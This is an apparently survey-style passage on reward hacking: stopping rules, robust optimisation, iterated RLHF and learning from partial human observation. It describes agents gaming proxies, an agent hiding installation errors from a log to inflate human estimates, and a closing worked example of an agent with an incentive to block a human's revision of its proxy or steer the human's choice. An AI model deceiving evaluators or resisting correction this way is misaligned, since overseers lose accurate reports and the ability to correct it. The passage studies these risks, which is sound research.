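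Without a penalty, optimising the proxy produced a worse policy than the base policy in every environment. In the traffic simulation, for example, the proxy was average speed, and the agent learned to block motorway on-ramps so that cars already on the motorway could move freely. With the occupancy penalty, the traffic agent improved on the base policy 84% as much as an agent trained on the true reward did. The figure was 86% in glucose control, but only 11% in the pandemic simulation, where the proxy leaves out the political cost of restrictions.

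These figures are somewhat optimistic because they are for the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, and a human who could measure true reward that well would have less need for a proxy.

### Planning for every correlated reward

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* keeps the same definition but replaces the lower bound with the exact worst case. It considers every true reward that has correlation r with the proxy and a fixed mean and standard deviation under the base policy. In the notation above, the worst possible gain is

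r · G1 − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − G1²).

This is Proposition 4 with the base policy as the reference and chi-squared distance as the measure. The first term rewards movement along the proxy, and the second penalises movement perpendicular to it. In the snake example, the guaranteed gain from always hunting rises from 0.22 to 0.25 standard deviations.

The earlier method's worst-case guarantee is small, and the paper calls it weak, but it is positive for exactly the same policies as the exact formula. A human who only wants to be certain of beating the base policy would therefore accept the same policies using either one. The human might still choose a different policy from among them, because the formula and the earlier bound rank them differently.

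A second version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as commuting time and acceleration, with unknown weights. This rules out many implausible rewards, and the human can see which weights would make a policy perform worst.

In the experiments, both versions had better worst-case returns than the earlier method and remained competitive on true reward. The better worst-case returns are not very surprising, since the new method optimises the worst case directly. When a test used features that were missing during training, the version with known features lost some of its advantage.

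The tests also revealed a weakness in how the earlier method estimates distance. Its second network received too little training, so the agent still visited states and actions that the base policy never visits. More training reduced these visits, but the evaluation left out any run that contained them, even though the worst possible reward there has no lower limit. The paper's bound on the estimation error shrinks roughly with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving the bound can take sixteen times as much data.

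Choosing r remains a problem. The researchers tried several values and kept the one whose policy had the best worst-case return. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose control. This method avoids using the true reward but does not estimate how well the proxy correlates with it. If the actual correlation is below the chosen value, the guarantee can fail, just as the stopping rule can fail when θ is too low.

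## Using the stopping point to decide when to revise the reward

When the stopping rule halts the agent, the human could find out more about the true reward, give the agent a better proxy and let it continue. Karwowski and colleagues suggest this and work out a first version in an appendix.

### An algorithm that requests a better proxy

The algorithm assumes an oracle, a procedure that takes the current proxy and an upper limit θ on the angle between that proxy and the true reward, and returns an improved proxy with a new limit. The limits must tend to zero over repeated requests. In practice, an expensive source such as expert judgement would have to serve as the oracle.

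1. The agent starts with a random policy, a random proxy and a limit of 90 degrees.
2. It finds the direction in which proxy reward rises fastest per unit of distance.
3. If this gain is below the stopping threshold, sin θ · ‖R1‖, the agent requests a new proxy and returns to step 2.
4. Otherwise it moves in this direction until the boundary of the polytope forces it to turn, then returns to step 2.
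5. The algorithm ends when no direction raises the current proxy.

According to Proposition 6, the algorithm ends at the best policy for the true reward. Every move passes the check in step 3, so by the stopping theorem the true reward never falls along the way. Karwowski and colleagues argue that the agent makes only finitely many requests, but they do not estimate how many, and they report no experiment.

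The steps above correct two errors in the published pseudocode. Its test wrongly compares the product of the occupancy measure and the direction with θ. The pseudocode also appears to keep the old direction after a request. If that direction lowers true reward, it will fail the test under every improved proxy, and the agent will keep making requests forever. A smaller problem is that a random proxy may be more than 90 degrees from the true reward, so the agent should make a request before its first move.

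### Two gaps in the guarantee

Even with these corrections, the algorithm ends at the best policy for the current proxy, which may not be the best for the true reward while θ is above zero.

This can happen in the polygon from the earlier planar example, with corners (0, 0), (2, 0), (2, 1) and (0, 2). Suppose the proxy points 30 degrees clockwise from (0, 1), the true reward points 20 degrees clockwise, and the limit is 15 degrees. An agent that starts at (1.9, 0.5) soon reaches the right-hand edge and follows it up to (2, 1), where the proxy is highest. Along this edge the proxy rises by 0.87 per unit of distance, far above the threshold of 0.26, so the agent makes no request. Its final true reward is 1.62, compared with 1.88 at (0, 2).

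The remedy is to add a check at the end. By the stopping theorem, the human can be sure a corner is best only if every edge leaving it lowers proxy reward by at least sin θ · ‖R1‖ per unit. The slanted edge leaving (2, 1) lowers it by only 0.06, so the agent should make another request. If the oracle returned a proxy at 22 degrees with a limit of 3 degrees, the agent could safely follow the slanted edge to (0, 2).

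The second gap arises when the true reward is perpendicular to the slanted edge, so that every policy on that edge is equally good. The proxy's gain along the edge is proportional to the sine of its angle to the true reward, and the threshold is proportional to the sine of a limit that is always larger than this angle. The agent therefore never passes the check, however good the proxy becomes. No true reward is lost, but the human must eventually decide that further requests are pointless.

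### How a smaller angle permits further optimisation

If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ, the path may turn up to 90° − θ away from the proxy. A better proxy points closer to the true reward and so allows sharper turns.

In the original planar example, the true reward points 45 degrees clockwise from the proxy (0, 1). Suppose the human starts with a limit of 50 degrees. The agent climbs to the slanted edge, where the true reward is 1.77, and then needs a better proxy.

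| Proxy, clockwise from (0, 1) | Limit θ | Largest safe turn | Turn needed to follow the edge | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 50° | 40° | 63°, towards (0, 2) | Request a new proxy |
| 30° | 20° | 70° | 87°, towards (2, 1) | Request a new proxy |
| 40° | 10° | 80° | 77°, towards (2, 1) | Continue to (2, 1) |

The second proxy already favours the right corner, but the human cannot yet be sure that it does. With the third proxy, the agent reaches (2, 1), and true reward rises from 1.77 to 2.12.

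More information about the first proxy would not have been enough here. The proxy is 45 degrees from the true reward, so no valid limit could be lower than 45, and the agent can follow the edge only if the limit is at most 27. But if the true reward had been only 20 degrees clockwise from the proxy, evidence that lowered the limit from 50 to 25 degrees would have let the agent follow the proxy to (0, 2), the best corner for that reward. A revision can therefore be useful even if the human keeps the proxy.

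### Estimating the angle from expert judgement

Karwowski and colleagues suggest that a human who learned the proxy from data can estimate θ from the learning method and the amount of data. If experts can evaluate true reward, even at great expense, the human can estimate θ directly.

The geometry shows roughly how much judgement this takes. True reward is a linear function of the occupancy measure, so exact scores for enough suitably varied policies determine it. The number needed is one more than the polytope's dimension, so the planar example takes three policies and a 14-by-14 grid with five actions takes 785. But someone with all those scores would no longer need a proxy.

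With fewer or noisier scores, the human can only estimate the angle, but the rule requires an upper limit on it. If the errors are equally likely in either direction, the actual angle exceeds the estimate about half the time. The human therefore has to add a safety margin, which makes the agent stop and request help more often.

### Revision by condition and revision by the clock

Under Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's protocol, the human returns at fixed intervals. Nothing checks the agent in between, so the guarantee requires a limit on the agent's speed. The stopping condition requires a check before every move, so a fast agent is no more dangerous than a slow one. It also saves human effort. In the example above, the agent needs no help while it climbs and makes both requests at the edge, whereas revisions at fixed intervals might interrupt the climb several times and then let the agent go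 past the edge.

The one advantage of revising on a fixed schedule is that it does not depend on θ. If the human sets this limit too low, the agent may never request a revision, and true reward may fall unnoticed. At a scheduled revision, the human would look at the result anyway. Someone unsure of θ could combine the two methods, revising when the condition fails or after a maximum interval, whichever comes first.

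### What a revision costs

A revision uses up human judgements, evaluations of true reward and time. Suppose the human makes Q judgements at a price of c each and E evaluations at a price of e each over T rounds. The total cost is then

cQ + eE + Σ_t [J_R0(π*) − J_R0(π_t)],

where π* is the best policy and π_t is the policy in round t. The last term is called regret, and it includes the reward that the human forgoes while the agent waits for a better proxy.

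In practice, a person's time is hard to express in units of reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024) therefore measures regret separately from query complexity, the number of pairs of responses that people have to compare.

While it waits, the agent in the example above can keep using the policy at the edge, which yields 0.35 less reward per run than the policy at (2, 1). If each of the two requests takes ten runs to answer, the human forgoes about 7 units of reward compared with getting immediate answers, but loses nothing compared with stopping for good. If each request takes human effort worth 1 unit of reward, the improvement makes up for both requests after six runs at (2, 1), so they are worthwhile unless the human is about to retire the agent.

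### How many comparisons learning requires

*Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) bounds the regret of a learner that receives one new comparison per round. If the reward is linear and the learner optimises an optimistic objective, which favours responses it knows little about, then with high probability its total regret after T rounds grows no faster than √T, apart from logarithmic factors.

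The average shortfall per round therefore shrinks like 1/√T, so halving it takes about four times as many rounds. With k comparisons per round, the bound on total regret shrinks by a factor of √k, and the bound on the average shortfall becomes proportional to 1/√(kT). This bound depends only on the total number of comparisons, so a hundred rounds with one comparison each give the same bound as ten rounds with ten each.

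Unlike the stopping theorem's guarantee, this one limits the sum of all shortfalls but allows true reward to fall in any particular round. It also relies heavily on the assumption of linearity, which lets a comparison between two responses provide information about many others.

Other algorithms also determine when to ask for human feedback, much like the stopping condition. In *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (2023), the learner requests a comparison when randomly varied versions of its reward model give sufficiently different predictions of which option the human would prefer. The paper proves that this gives a nearly optimal trade-off between regret and the number of queries. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reduces the number of queries by choosing the most informative comparisons and updating less often, which also lets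 several people answer in parallel.

### Relearning the reward between rounds

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the proxy is a reward model trained to predict which responses people prefer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied the case where this model stays fixed. But as the agent improves, it produces responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that standard methods estimate the reward model consistently only for the first policy update, and that even unlimited data may not lead to the best policy. Retraining after every update would take too much computation, so the paper's method corrects the model for the change in responses without collecting new labels.

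Developers often repeat the whole process instead, collecting new preferences and training a new reward model. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied four such rounds. In each round, a language model with 410 million parameters gave two answers to each of 1,000 instructions. A reward model with 7 billion parameters simulated the human and chose the better answer. A proxy model with 70 million parameters learned from these choices, and the language model then trained on the proxy for 6,000 steps. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that researchers make the simulated human much larger than the proxy because real preferences are too complex for a proxy to capture fully.

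Wolf and colleagues compared several ways of carrying information from one round to the next, mostly with eight training runs for each.

| Choice | Options | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Latest round, all rounds, or a sample from all rounds | Using all rounds worked best |
| Reward model | Latest model, or a combination of all models so far | Little difference with small models |
| Starting policy | Original policy, latest policy, or a blend | The original policy was the most robust |

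Overoptimisation decreased from round to round. In the first round, true reward fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from the original policy exceeded about 200. By the fourth round, true reward stayed positive beyond that point with every way of combining the preference data, as long as training restarted from the original policy. But gains flattened after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four.

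Policies that had already deteriorated often failed to recover. When each round continued from the latest policy, overoptimisation happened again in round two and did lasting damage, and average true reward did not rise above zero in rounds three and four. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the policy becoming too predictable, which leaves it few alternatives to learn from. Blending the latest policy with its own starting point improved results steadily on average but did not rescue the worst runs. Restarting from the original policy avoided the problem but discarded what the policy had learned.

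Wolf and colleagues' results show that a better proxy may come too late for a damaged policy. This matters for the algorithm by Karwowski and colleagues, in which the agent continues from where it stopped. But Wolf and colleagues trained for a fixed number of steps and did not stop when true reward peaked, so their results don't show that a policy stopped in time would have the same difficulty. They recommend early stopping for anyone who does not restart from the original policy.

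Wolf and colleagues also discuss whether the rounds converge. A reward model is stable if, after the policy has optimised it, retraining on the new responses gives the same model again. A known theorem shows that repeated retraining approaches a unique stable model, with the error shrinking by a constant factor each round, if the training loss is smooth and strongly convex and the responses change only slightly when the reward model does. Wolf and colleagues point out that the condition on responses generally fails, because a small change in reward can lead to a very different policy. This also happens in a polytope when the best policy jumps to another corner.

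The method also takes a lot of computation. Even with these small models, each four-round run took about 35 hours on one high-end graphics processor, and evaluating the results took another 18.

### Checking for a decline during training

In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) ran the experiments closest to condition-triggered revision. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan AI alignment experiments. A copy of each model served as its proxy grader, and a stronger language model served as the expert.

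In Ye and Benton's first method, training pauses every 50 steps while the expert grades 100 new samples. If the average grade has fallen by at least one standard deviation since the last check, the expert gives more detailed feedback, which goes into a new prompt for the proxy. This condition requires neither θ nor occupancy measures, but it detects a decline only after it has begun. They check so often because they found overoptimisation hard to reverse.

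They compared the results with training directly on the expert's grades. For stories, the first method achieved up to 35% of direct training's improvement using about 3,000 expert samples, roughly a fiftieth as many. Revisions after the first added little. For research plans, the method also achieved about 35%, but training on the original proxy and stopping at the right checkpoint achieved 39%. Most of the expert samples were used to check for a decline and choose between candidate proxies.

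The revised proxies also agreed with the expert less on the trained model's stories than the first proxies had on the untrained model's stories. Optimisation made the stories harder for the proxy to judge, and the new prompts did not improve the proxy enough to compensate. Karwowski and colleagues, by contrast, assume an oracle whose proxies come ever closer to the true reward.

Ye and Benton's second method revises the proxy on a fixed schedule, fine-tuning it every few hundred steps on the expert's written assessments of new samples. For stories, this achieved about 80% of the possible improvement with up to 20 times fewer expert samples, and all of the improvement with 3 times fewer. For research plans, it achieved all of the improvement with 10 times fewer. The two methods also update the proxy in different ways, so these results don't show that revising on a schedule works better than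 revising when a condition is met. Fine-tuning probably explains most of the difference, since the resulting proxies were more robust and the exact interval mattered little.

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, tested how often to update. They trained a language model with 9 billion parameters on choices from a simulated human and compared these schedules:

- The reward model learns once, after all the choices are in.
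- A new reward model and a new policy learn from all the data so far after every 400 batches, or 25,600 choices.
- Both models receive small updates after every batch of 64 choices.

They note that shorter periods bring larger gains but require training new models more often, which soon becomes impractical. Small continuous updates avoid this repeated training. Their best algorithm needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match what learning the reward only once achieved with 200,000, partly because it updates frequently and partly because it selects responses that are informative about the reward. Earlier versions with continuous updates collapsed after some number of batches, but adding a small positive constant to each learning signal prevented this.

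### Predicting the gain before optimisation

A human might also test a proxy before letting an agent optimise it. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) proposes a way to predict how much a small amount of optimisation will improve human-judged quality.

They start from a fixed collection of items, such as summaries, each with a proxy score r and a human rating J. Optimisation gives each item a weight proportional to e^(tr), so a larger t favours items with high proxy scores. Let d be the KL divergence between the new weights and the original equal weights. The predicted gain in average human rating is then

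A√d + Bd.

For small t, the gain is about t times the covariance of J and r, and d is about t²σ_r²/2, where σ_r is the standard deviation of the proxy scores. Eliminating t gives

A = √2 · Cov(J, r)/σ_r,

which is √2 times the standard deviation of the human ratings times their correlation with the proxy. B depends on whether items with extreme proxy scores are better or worse than average, with a correction for skewed scores. Two proxies can therefore have the same correlation with human ratings but produce different gains. If A is 1 and B is −1, for example, the predicted gain is 0.09 at d = 0.01 and 0.22 at d = 0.10, so ten times the divergence brings only 2.4 times the gain.

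To test the formula, Choi and colleagues estimated A and B from 30% of the items in each dataset and predicted the gain on the rest. In most tests, one person's rating served as the proxy and the other people's ratings as true quality. In one test, the language model GPT-4o supplied the proxy scores. The table gives the results at d = 0.10, in each dataset's own units.

| Data | Average gain | Average error with A and B | Average error with A alone |
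|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, human proxy | 0.215 | 0.017 | 0.031 |
| Summaries, GPT-4o proxy | 0.068 | 0.012 | 0.017 |
| Translations, human proxy | 0.852 | 0.085 | 0.130 |
| Stories, human proxy | 0.333 | 0.015 | 0.016 |

The errors amount to between 4% and 17% of the gain. More flexible statistical methods did about as well with the same information.

However, these tests reweight existing items and don't train a model. Choi and colleagues also trained a language model on a proxy three times, with a second reward model in place of human raters. The average gain was 0.021, about half of what ideal reweighting would have achieved at the same divergence. The formula's average error was 0.017, hardly better than the error of 0.021 from predicting no gain.

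The formula also covers only very gentle optimisation, since it was checked mainly up to d = 0.10. Even generating two responses and keeping the higher-scoring one typically gives a divergence of about 0.19. Wolf and colleagues' policies reached divergences in the hundreds, although the two studies measure divergence slightly differently. A negative B means gains are starting to level off, but it does not predict where true quality will begin to fall, so it cannot replace a stopping rule.

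The method takes little work for a human choosing between proxies. Rating 300 items a second time takes 300 extra judgements, and the human can reuse the ratings for several proxies as long as the items and the standard of quality stay the same. Each new proxy requires its own estimates of A and B. Once training has changed the agent's responses, the human may also need new ratings, and Choi and colleagues warn that re-estimating A and B is not sufficient when training and human feedback alternate.

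## What the human must know and observe

Whether the human revises the proxy or stops the agent, the guarantees hold only if the human has certain information about their own values and about what the agent has done.

| Method | What the human must know | What the human must observe |
|---|---|---|
| One proxy, all other attributes held fixed | True utility U as a function of the proxy attributes, with the others at their current levels | The initial state |
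| Revision with an efficient agent | Which attributes are most sensitive, U as a function of those attributes, the size of the safe neighbourhood and a limit on the agent's speed | The state at every revision |
| Revision with all other attributes held fixed | Which attributes are most and least sensitive, and U as a function of those two | The state at every revision |
| Stopping rule | An upper limit on the reward angle θ | The occupancy measure of each policy on the path |
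| Neth's weaker scheme, described below | Nothing about U in advance | Whether true utility is rising or falling |

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the human has all the information their results require, and leave limits on human rationality to future work. If the proxy has a single attribute, any increasing function of that attribute will do, so the human only has to identify the right attribute. With two or more attributes, the human also needs roughly the right weights.

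### The circularity objection

A NeurIPS reviewer of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper objected that nobody can compute the most sensitive attributes without knowing U, and that someone who knew U could use it as the proxy. The reviewer added that sensitivity also depends on the constraint function C, which seems hard to find out in a complex environment. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell replied, but the reviewer wrote that the reply had not really addressed these comments.

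Neth also objects that the human must be able to measure every attribute, because different attributes belong in the proxy in different states. But people use proxies largely because some attributes are hard or impossible to measure. He adds that measuring sensitivity requires measuring true utility, which proxies are also meant to make unnecessary.

Whether the objection holds depends partly on why the proxy is incomplete. The model formally limits how many attributes a proxy can include, not what the human knows. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell attribute this limit to both engineering and cognitive constraints. If the constraint is only an engineering one, a human could know U perfectly and still be unable to give it to the agent, so the objection fails. The same distinction helps answer Neth. A company might survey its users' well-being once a quarter, which is often enough for revising the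 proxy but too infrequent for a system that needs a score for every recommendation. But if the human cannot state U even to themselves, the objection stands.

### Could local comparisons be enough?

The best reply in that case is that the human needs only local comparisons, which may be much easier than writing down U. For example, moving a little of the resource from beauty to happiness improves the world exactly when happiness is the more sensitive attribute. Sensitivity already combines U and C, so the human can judge whether the move is an improvement without being able to write down either function.

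Finding the most sensitive of 100 attributes takes 99 such comparisons, and finding both the most and the least sensitive takes 148. By contrast, a full table of U has 10^100 entries if each attribute has ten levels. Another reviewer pointed to the field of preference elicitation, which studies how to learn people's utilities from specific questions.

The saving is much smaller if U is additively separable, as several of the stronger results assume. The human could then describe U with 100 separate curves, each specified at ten levels, for a total of 1,000 numbers. Eleven revisions with 99 comparisons each would take slightly more answers (1,089), although yes-or-no answers are easier to give than numbers and much of the ranking may carry over from one revision to the next.

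The reply succeeds only if someone can show that people are able to make comparisons covering every attribute that matters, including any they have not thought of. The first reviewer considered this a large part of the difficulty, because people do not know all the attributes their utility is most sensitive to.

Optimising a proxy can lower true utility if the human overlooks an attribute. In an example constructed for illustration, true utility is x + y + z, and an attribute at level s uses 2^s of the 24 available units of a resource. The three attributes initially use 6, 16 and 2 units respectively, and the human has never thought about z. They correctly judge that x is more sensitive than y, so they choose x as the proxy. If the agent moves a unit from y to x, true utility rises from 7.58 to 7.71. But an efficient agent may equally take the unit from z, which lowers true utility to 6.81.

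The comparisons must also concern trades the agent can actually make. If the human thinks gaining a little happiness means losing only a little beauty, when it actually means losing a lot, they may answer correctly about the trade they imagine and still choose the wrong proxy. Trying small changes would reveal the actual trade-off, but only between attributes the human can observe.

Occasional wrong answers matter less if they occur mainly when two sensitivities are close. At (3.30, 3.34) in the running example, happiness is only slightly more sensitive than beauty. If the human picks beauty by mistake and the agent raises it by 0.1 before the next revision, true utility falls by 0.01. If the agent raises it by 0.5, true utility falls by 0.30. The reply therefore works best with short intervals between revisions, which also require more comparisons.

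The circularity objection is weaker against the stopping rule, because a human can know an upper limit on θ without knowing the true reward. Many true rewards are consistent with the same limit. But the human needs evidence that the limit covers every policy, including kinds of behaviour nobody has seen yet. The rule offers no protection if the limit is too low.

### Neth's weaker scheme

Despite his objections, Neth accepts that people can sometimes avoid harm by changing the proxy. He suggests the simpler strategy described earlier, which is to stop when true utility starts to fall and then look for a better proxy. He calls this "chill optimization". It requires only a general sense of whether things are getting better or worse, but it doesn't guarantee reaching the best state or even improving on the initial one.

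In the running example, suppose the agent starts at (4, 2) and the human can only use happiness as a proxy. True utility falls from the first step, so the human stops. With no better proxy to try, they stay near a true utility of 6, although 6.64 is possible. The scheme limits the damage from each attempt but not the total, so a human who can think of many proxies, all of them bad, may lose a little more true utility with each one before noticing.

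Neth considers the method plausible for public policy, where a government could stop pursuing a target once it noticed things getting worse, although legal or institutional reasons may prevent it from stopping. He also considers it plausible for AI systems, as long as people can switch them off. But he acknowledges that it is often hard to know whether true utility is rising or falling, or why.

### When the harm appears late

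Neth mentions that optimisation may affect true utility only after a delay. An example constructed for illustration shows how much this can matter. The agent starts at (1, 4.17) in the running example, the proxy is happiness, and neither attribute can fall below zero. The agent raises happiness by 0.5 in each interval until it reaches the maximum of 4.25. The human notices changes in happiness immediately but changes in beauty only two intervals later, and stops the agent at the first revision where things seem to have got worse.

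| Revision | Happiness | Beauty | True utility | True utility as it appears to the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 4.17 | 5.17 | 5.17 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 4.10 | 5.60 | 5.67 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| 3 | 2.50 | 3.84 | 6.34 | 6.60 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 3.58 | 6.58 | 7.00 |
| 5 | 3.50 | 3.12 | 6.62 | 7.34 |
| 6 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 | 7.58 |
| 7 | 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 | 7.37 |

Without the delay, the human would stop at revision 6 with a true utility of 6.00. The delay makes revision 6 look like the best result so far, so the human doesn't stop until revision 7, when no beauty is left and true utility is below its initial level. Even then the decline looks mild. The apparent value drops to 6.25 and then to 4.25 over the next two intervals, although the agent has already stopped.

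More frequent revisions don't solve this problem. If the human checks five times as often, but the agent works at the same speed and beauty takes just as long to register, the human still sees no decline until the agent has reached its final state. Slowing the agent helps. If it raises happiness by only 0.1 per original interval, the human stops it at a true utility of 6.58. The agent can keep doing harm for up to the delay plus one interval, so the speed limit must account for both.

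### Attributes that the human barely notices

If the human never notices the loss of beauty, they see happiness rising and have no reason to stop, so the outcome is the same as with a fixed proxy. Neth also considers optimising several proxies together, but this doesn't help if none of them covers the missing attribute.

However, the weaker scheme can work even when the human perceives beauty quite poorly. Suppose the human watches continuously and without delay, but registers only a fraction of every change in beauty. If they register half, they stop the agent at a true utility of 6.47, close to the maximum of 6.64. If they register a tenth, they stop it at 5.05. If they register less than about one nineteenth, they never stop it, because each gain in happiness seems to outweigh the loss of beauty all the way to the corner.

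### Changes with other causes

In the basic model, only the agent changes the world. Neth points out that in reality true utility might fall because of a natural disaster or an adversary, even while the agent is doing good. The human then has to work out what caused the change.

Changes in true utility that the agent does not cause can lead the human to stop it too late or too early. If the run in the table had no delay, the agent would change true utility by +0.43 in the first interval, −0.62 in the sixth and −1.75 in the seventh. Suppose an unrelated trend adds 0.7 to true utility in every interval. The human then sees a gain of 0.08 in the sixth interval and lets the agent continue, stopping it only after the much larger loss in the seventh. If the trend instead subtracts 0.5 per interval, the human sees a loss of 0.07 in the first interval, stops a useful agent at once and misses most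 of the possible gain.

The human needs to know whether the world is better than it would have been without the agent. Correctly sensing whether life is getting better or worse is not enough, because life could have changed without the agent too. Impact measures have difficulty with the same comparison when something changes on its own, such as a tree growing.

Neth notes that outside forces may also stop the agent from driving the unmentioned attributes to their minimum, but he thinks relying on this would be unwise. Outside changes can equally move the world into a state where the proxy no longer works.

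### What an agent learns from someone who sees only part of its work

In the models discussed so far, the human judges true utility for themselves. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study reinforcement learning from human feedback when the person comparing the agent's runs sees only part of each one. They suggest that this partial view may be one reason a proxy omits attributes, as it does in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

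In one model, the agent observes everything, while the human receives only partial observations, such as a log file. To compare two runs, the human uses these observations to form a belief about each run, which assigns a probability to every sequence of states that might have occurred. The human then estimates each run's expected return under this belief and usually chooses the run with the higher estimate. The learning algorithm is built on the false assumption that the human saw everything.

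Let J(π) be the true expected return of a policy π, and J_obs(π) the average return that the human would estimate from what they see. Lang and colleagues prove that if each state always produces the same observation, then with unlimited comparisons the algorithm learns to maximise J_obs. More feedback of this kind therefore only makes the agent better at producing runs that look good, and does not correct the objective.

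They also prove what goes wrong when the resulting policy is not truly optimal. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which the human overestimates a policy's return, counting runs they do not overestimate as zero, and let E⁻ be the corresponding average for underestimation. Then for every policy

J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻.

The learned policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than a truly optimal policy that does not maximise J_obs, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger. It must therefore have a higher E⁺, a lower E⁻, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first case deceptive inflation, because the agent looks better by making the human overestimate it. They call the second overjustification, because the agent gives up true return while making the human underestimate it less.

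In one example of deceptive inflation, an agent installs software and can hide error messages from the log. The following numbers are made up for illustration. Installation succeeds half the time. Success is worth 2, a failure with an error message −1, a failure with a hidden message −2, and not trying 0. When the log is empty, the human thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent hid a failure and a 90% chance that it did not try.

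| Policy | True expected return | Return as the human estimates it |
|---|---|---|
| Install and show errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Install and hide errors | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Do not try | 0.0 | −0.2 |

The agent learns to hide errors. If the human thought that an empty log meant a hidden failure more than half the time, showing errors would look better, and the agent would learn to show them.

But too much suspicion can also cause problems. In another example, a successful installation leaves no message by default, and the human suspects that the agent did nothing. The agent then learns to produce a long log that the human would rather not read. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

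If the human knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned perfectly about the environment, J_obs would equal J, even if they observed nothing. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. The circularity objection also applies here, because someone with that much knowledge could evaluate the policy directly.

### Correcting for what the human did not see

A learning algorithm could instead account for the human's limited view. Lang and colleagues assume that the algorithm is given the human's exact beliefs after every observation and has unlimited comparisons. Even then, it can determine the true return function only up to an additive constant and what they call the ambiguity. The ambiguity is the set of changes to the return function that a change in reward could produce and that average to zero under the human's belief after every observation. These changes do not affect the human's choices.

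In the installation example, a successful run looks the same whether or not the agent would have hidden errors. Suppose that after a success the human thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent had suppressed error messages. The comparisons then determine only the weighted average of the values of the two kinds of success. An average of 2 is consistent with both being worth 2, but also with an ordinary success being worth 1 and one with suppressed messages being worth 11. An agent that optimised the second pair of values would suppress error messages even though the algorithm modelled the human perfectly. Unlike potential shaping, this ambiguity can change which policy is best.

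The example with the long log has no ambiguity, and the comparisons determine the return function up to a constant. Lang and colleagues also tested four small cases with simulated humans. The standard method failed in all four, while the corrected method found the best policy in three. They attribute one of those successes to luck, because the theory predicted remaining ambiguity. They also prove that when no ambiguity remains, sufficiently small errors in the model of the human's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return.

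### Beliefs about features

People rarely assign probabilities to everything that might have happened in a complex environment. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) therefore assumes that people think in terms of features, such as whether a robot grasped a ball. The true return is a weighted sum of the features actually present in a run, and the human's feedback is a sum with the same weights over the features they believe are present.

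In an early experiment, evaluators watched a simulated robot hand on video and sometimes thought it was holding a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. An algorithm that accounted for this mistake could attribute the evaluators' praise to grasping rather than to hovering in front of the ball.

Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the human's beliefs about different observations vary enough. Formally, every feature vector that can occur must be a linear combination of feature vectors the human sometimes believes to have occurred. In the running example, the two features are happiness and beauty. If the algorithm knows that the human notices half of the beauty present, it can infer the correct weight for beauty by doubling the apparent one. If the human never notices any beauty, feedback cannot reveal its weight.

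The algorithm may not need an exact model of the human's beliefs. A broader model is enough if it can represent every return function and every pattern of feedback compatible with the true one, and if its own ambiguity is zero. Lang and Forré suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model, but the proposal is preliminary and they have not tested it.

The algorithm, rather than the human, may have the limited view. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, analyse an algorithm that has to estimate hidden states, such as a user's goals, with an imperfect model. Their bound on the error in the learned reward has three parts. One shrinks as people make more comparisons, another comes from a technical adjustment that keeps the estimate stable, and the third depends on the model's accuracy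 and is not removed by further comparisons.

Lang and colleagues suggest combining judgements based on partial observations, which are easy to collect, with some based on complete observations, which are harder to collect. They also suggest letting people question the agent about what it did, but getting reliable answers remains an unsolved problem. Their model avoids this problem by assuming that what the human sees depends only on the state of the environment, not on what the agent tells them.

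## Agents that anticipate or influence the revision

The guarantees for revised proxies assume that the agent treats each proxy as permanent. An agent that expected revisions might try to prevent them, behave differently before they happen, or change what the human wants. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the agent must not hinder the human's ability to adjust the proxy, but their model includes no action that would let the agent interfere.

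### Why an agent might resist a new proxy

The following version of the running example, constructed for illustration, has two intervals with one revision between them. It shows what changes if the agent looks ahead. The agent starts at (2, 4) with happiness, x, as its proxy. It can raise the attribute in its proxy by up to 2 per interval, and neither attribute can fall below zero. The agent knows about the revision and aims to maximise the sum of x's values at the end of each interval.

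After the first interval the state is (4, 2). Beauty is now four times as sensitive as happiness, so the human wants to make y the proxy.

| What happens at the revision | State after the second interval | Total of x | Final true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The human replaces x with y | (2, 4) | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| The human switches the agent off | (4, 2) | 8.00 | 6.00 |
| The agent prevents any change | (4.25, 0) | 8.25 | 4.25 |

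The agent would give up any amount of happiness below 2.25 units to prevent the human from replacing its proxy. Judged by the old proxy, replacement is much worse than being switched off, because the agent would lower happiness itself under the new one. If the human switched it off, happiness would stay at 4 and the agent would lose only 0.25, so its motive has little to do with self-preservation.

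The incentive depends on how the agent values the future. If it instead counts its score on whichever proxy is in force at the time, accepting the replacement yields 4 + 4 = 8, and preventing it would add only 0.25. But such an agent has a new incentive to steer the human towards proxies on which it can score highly.

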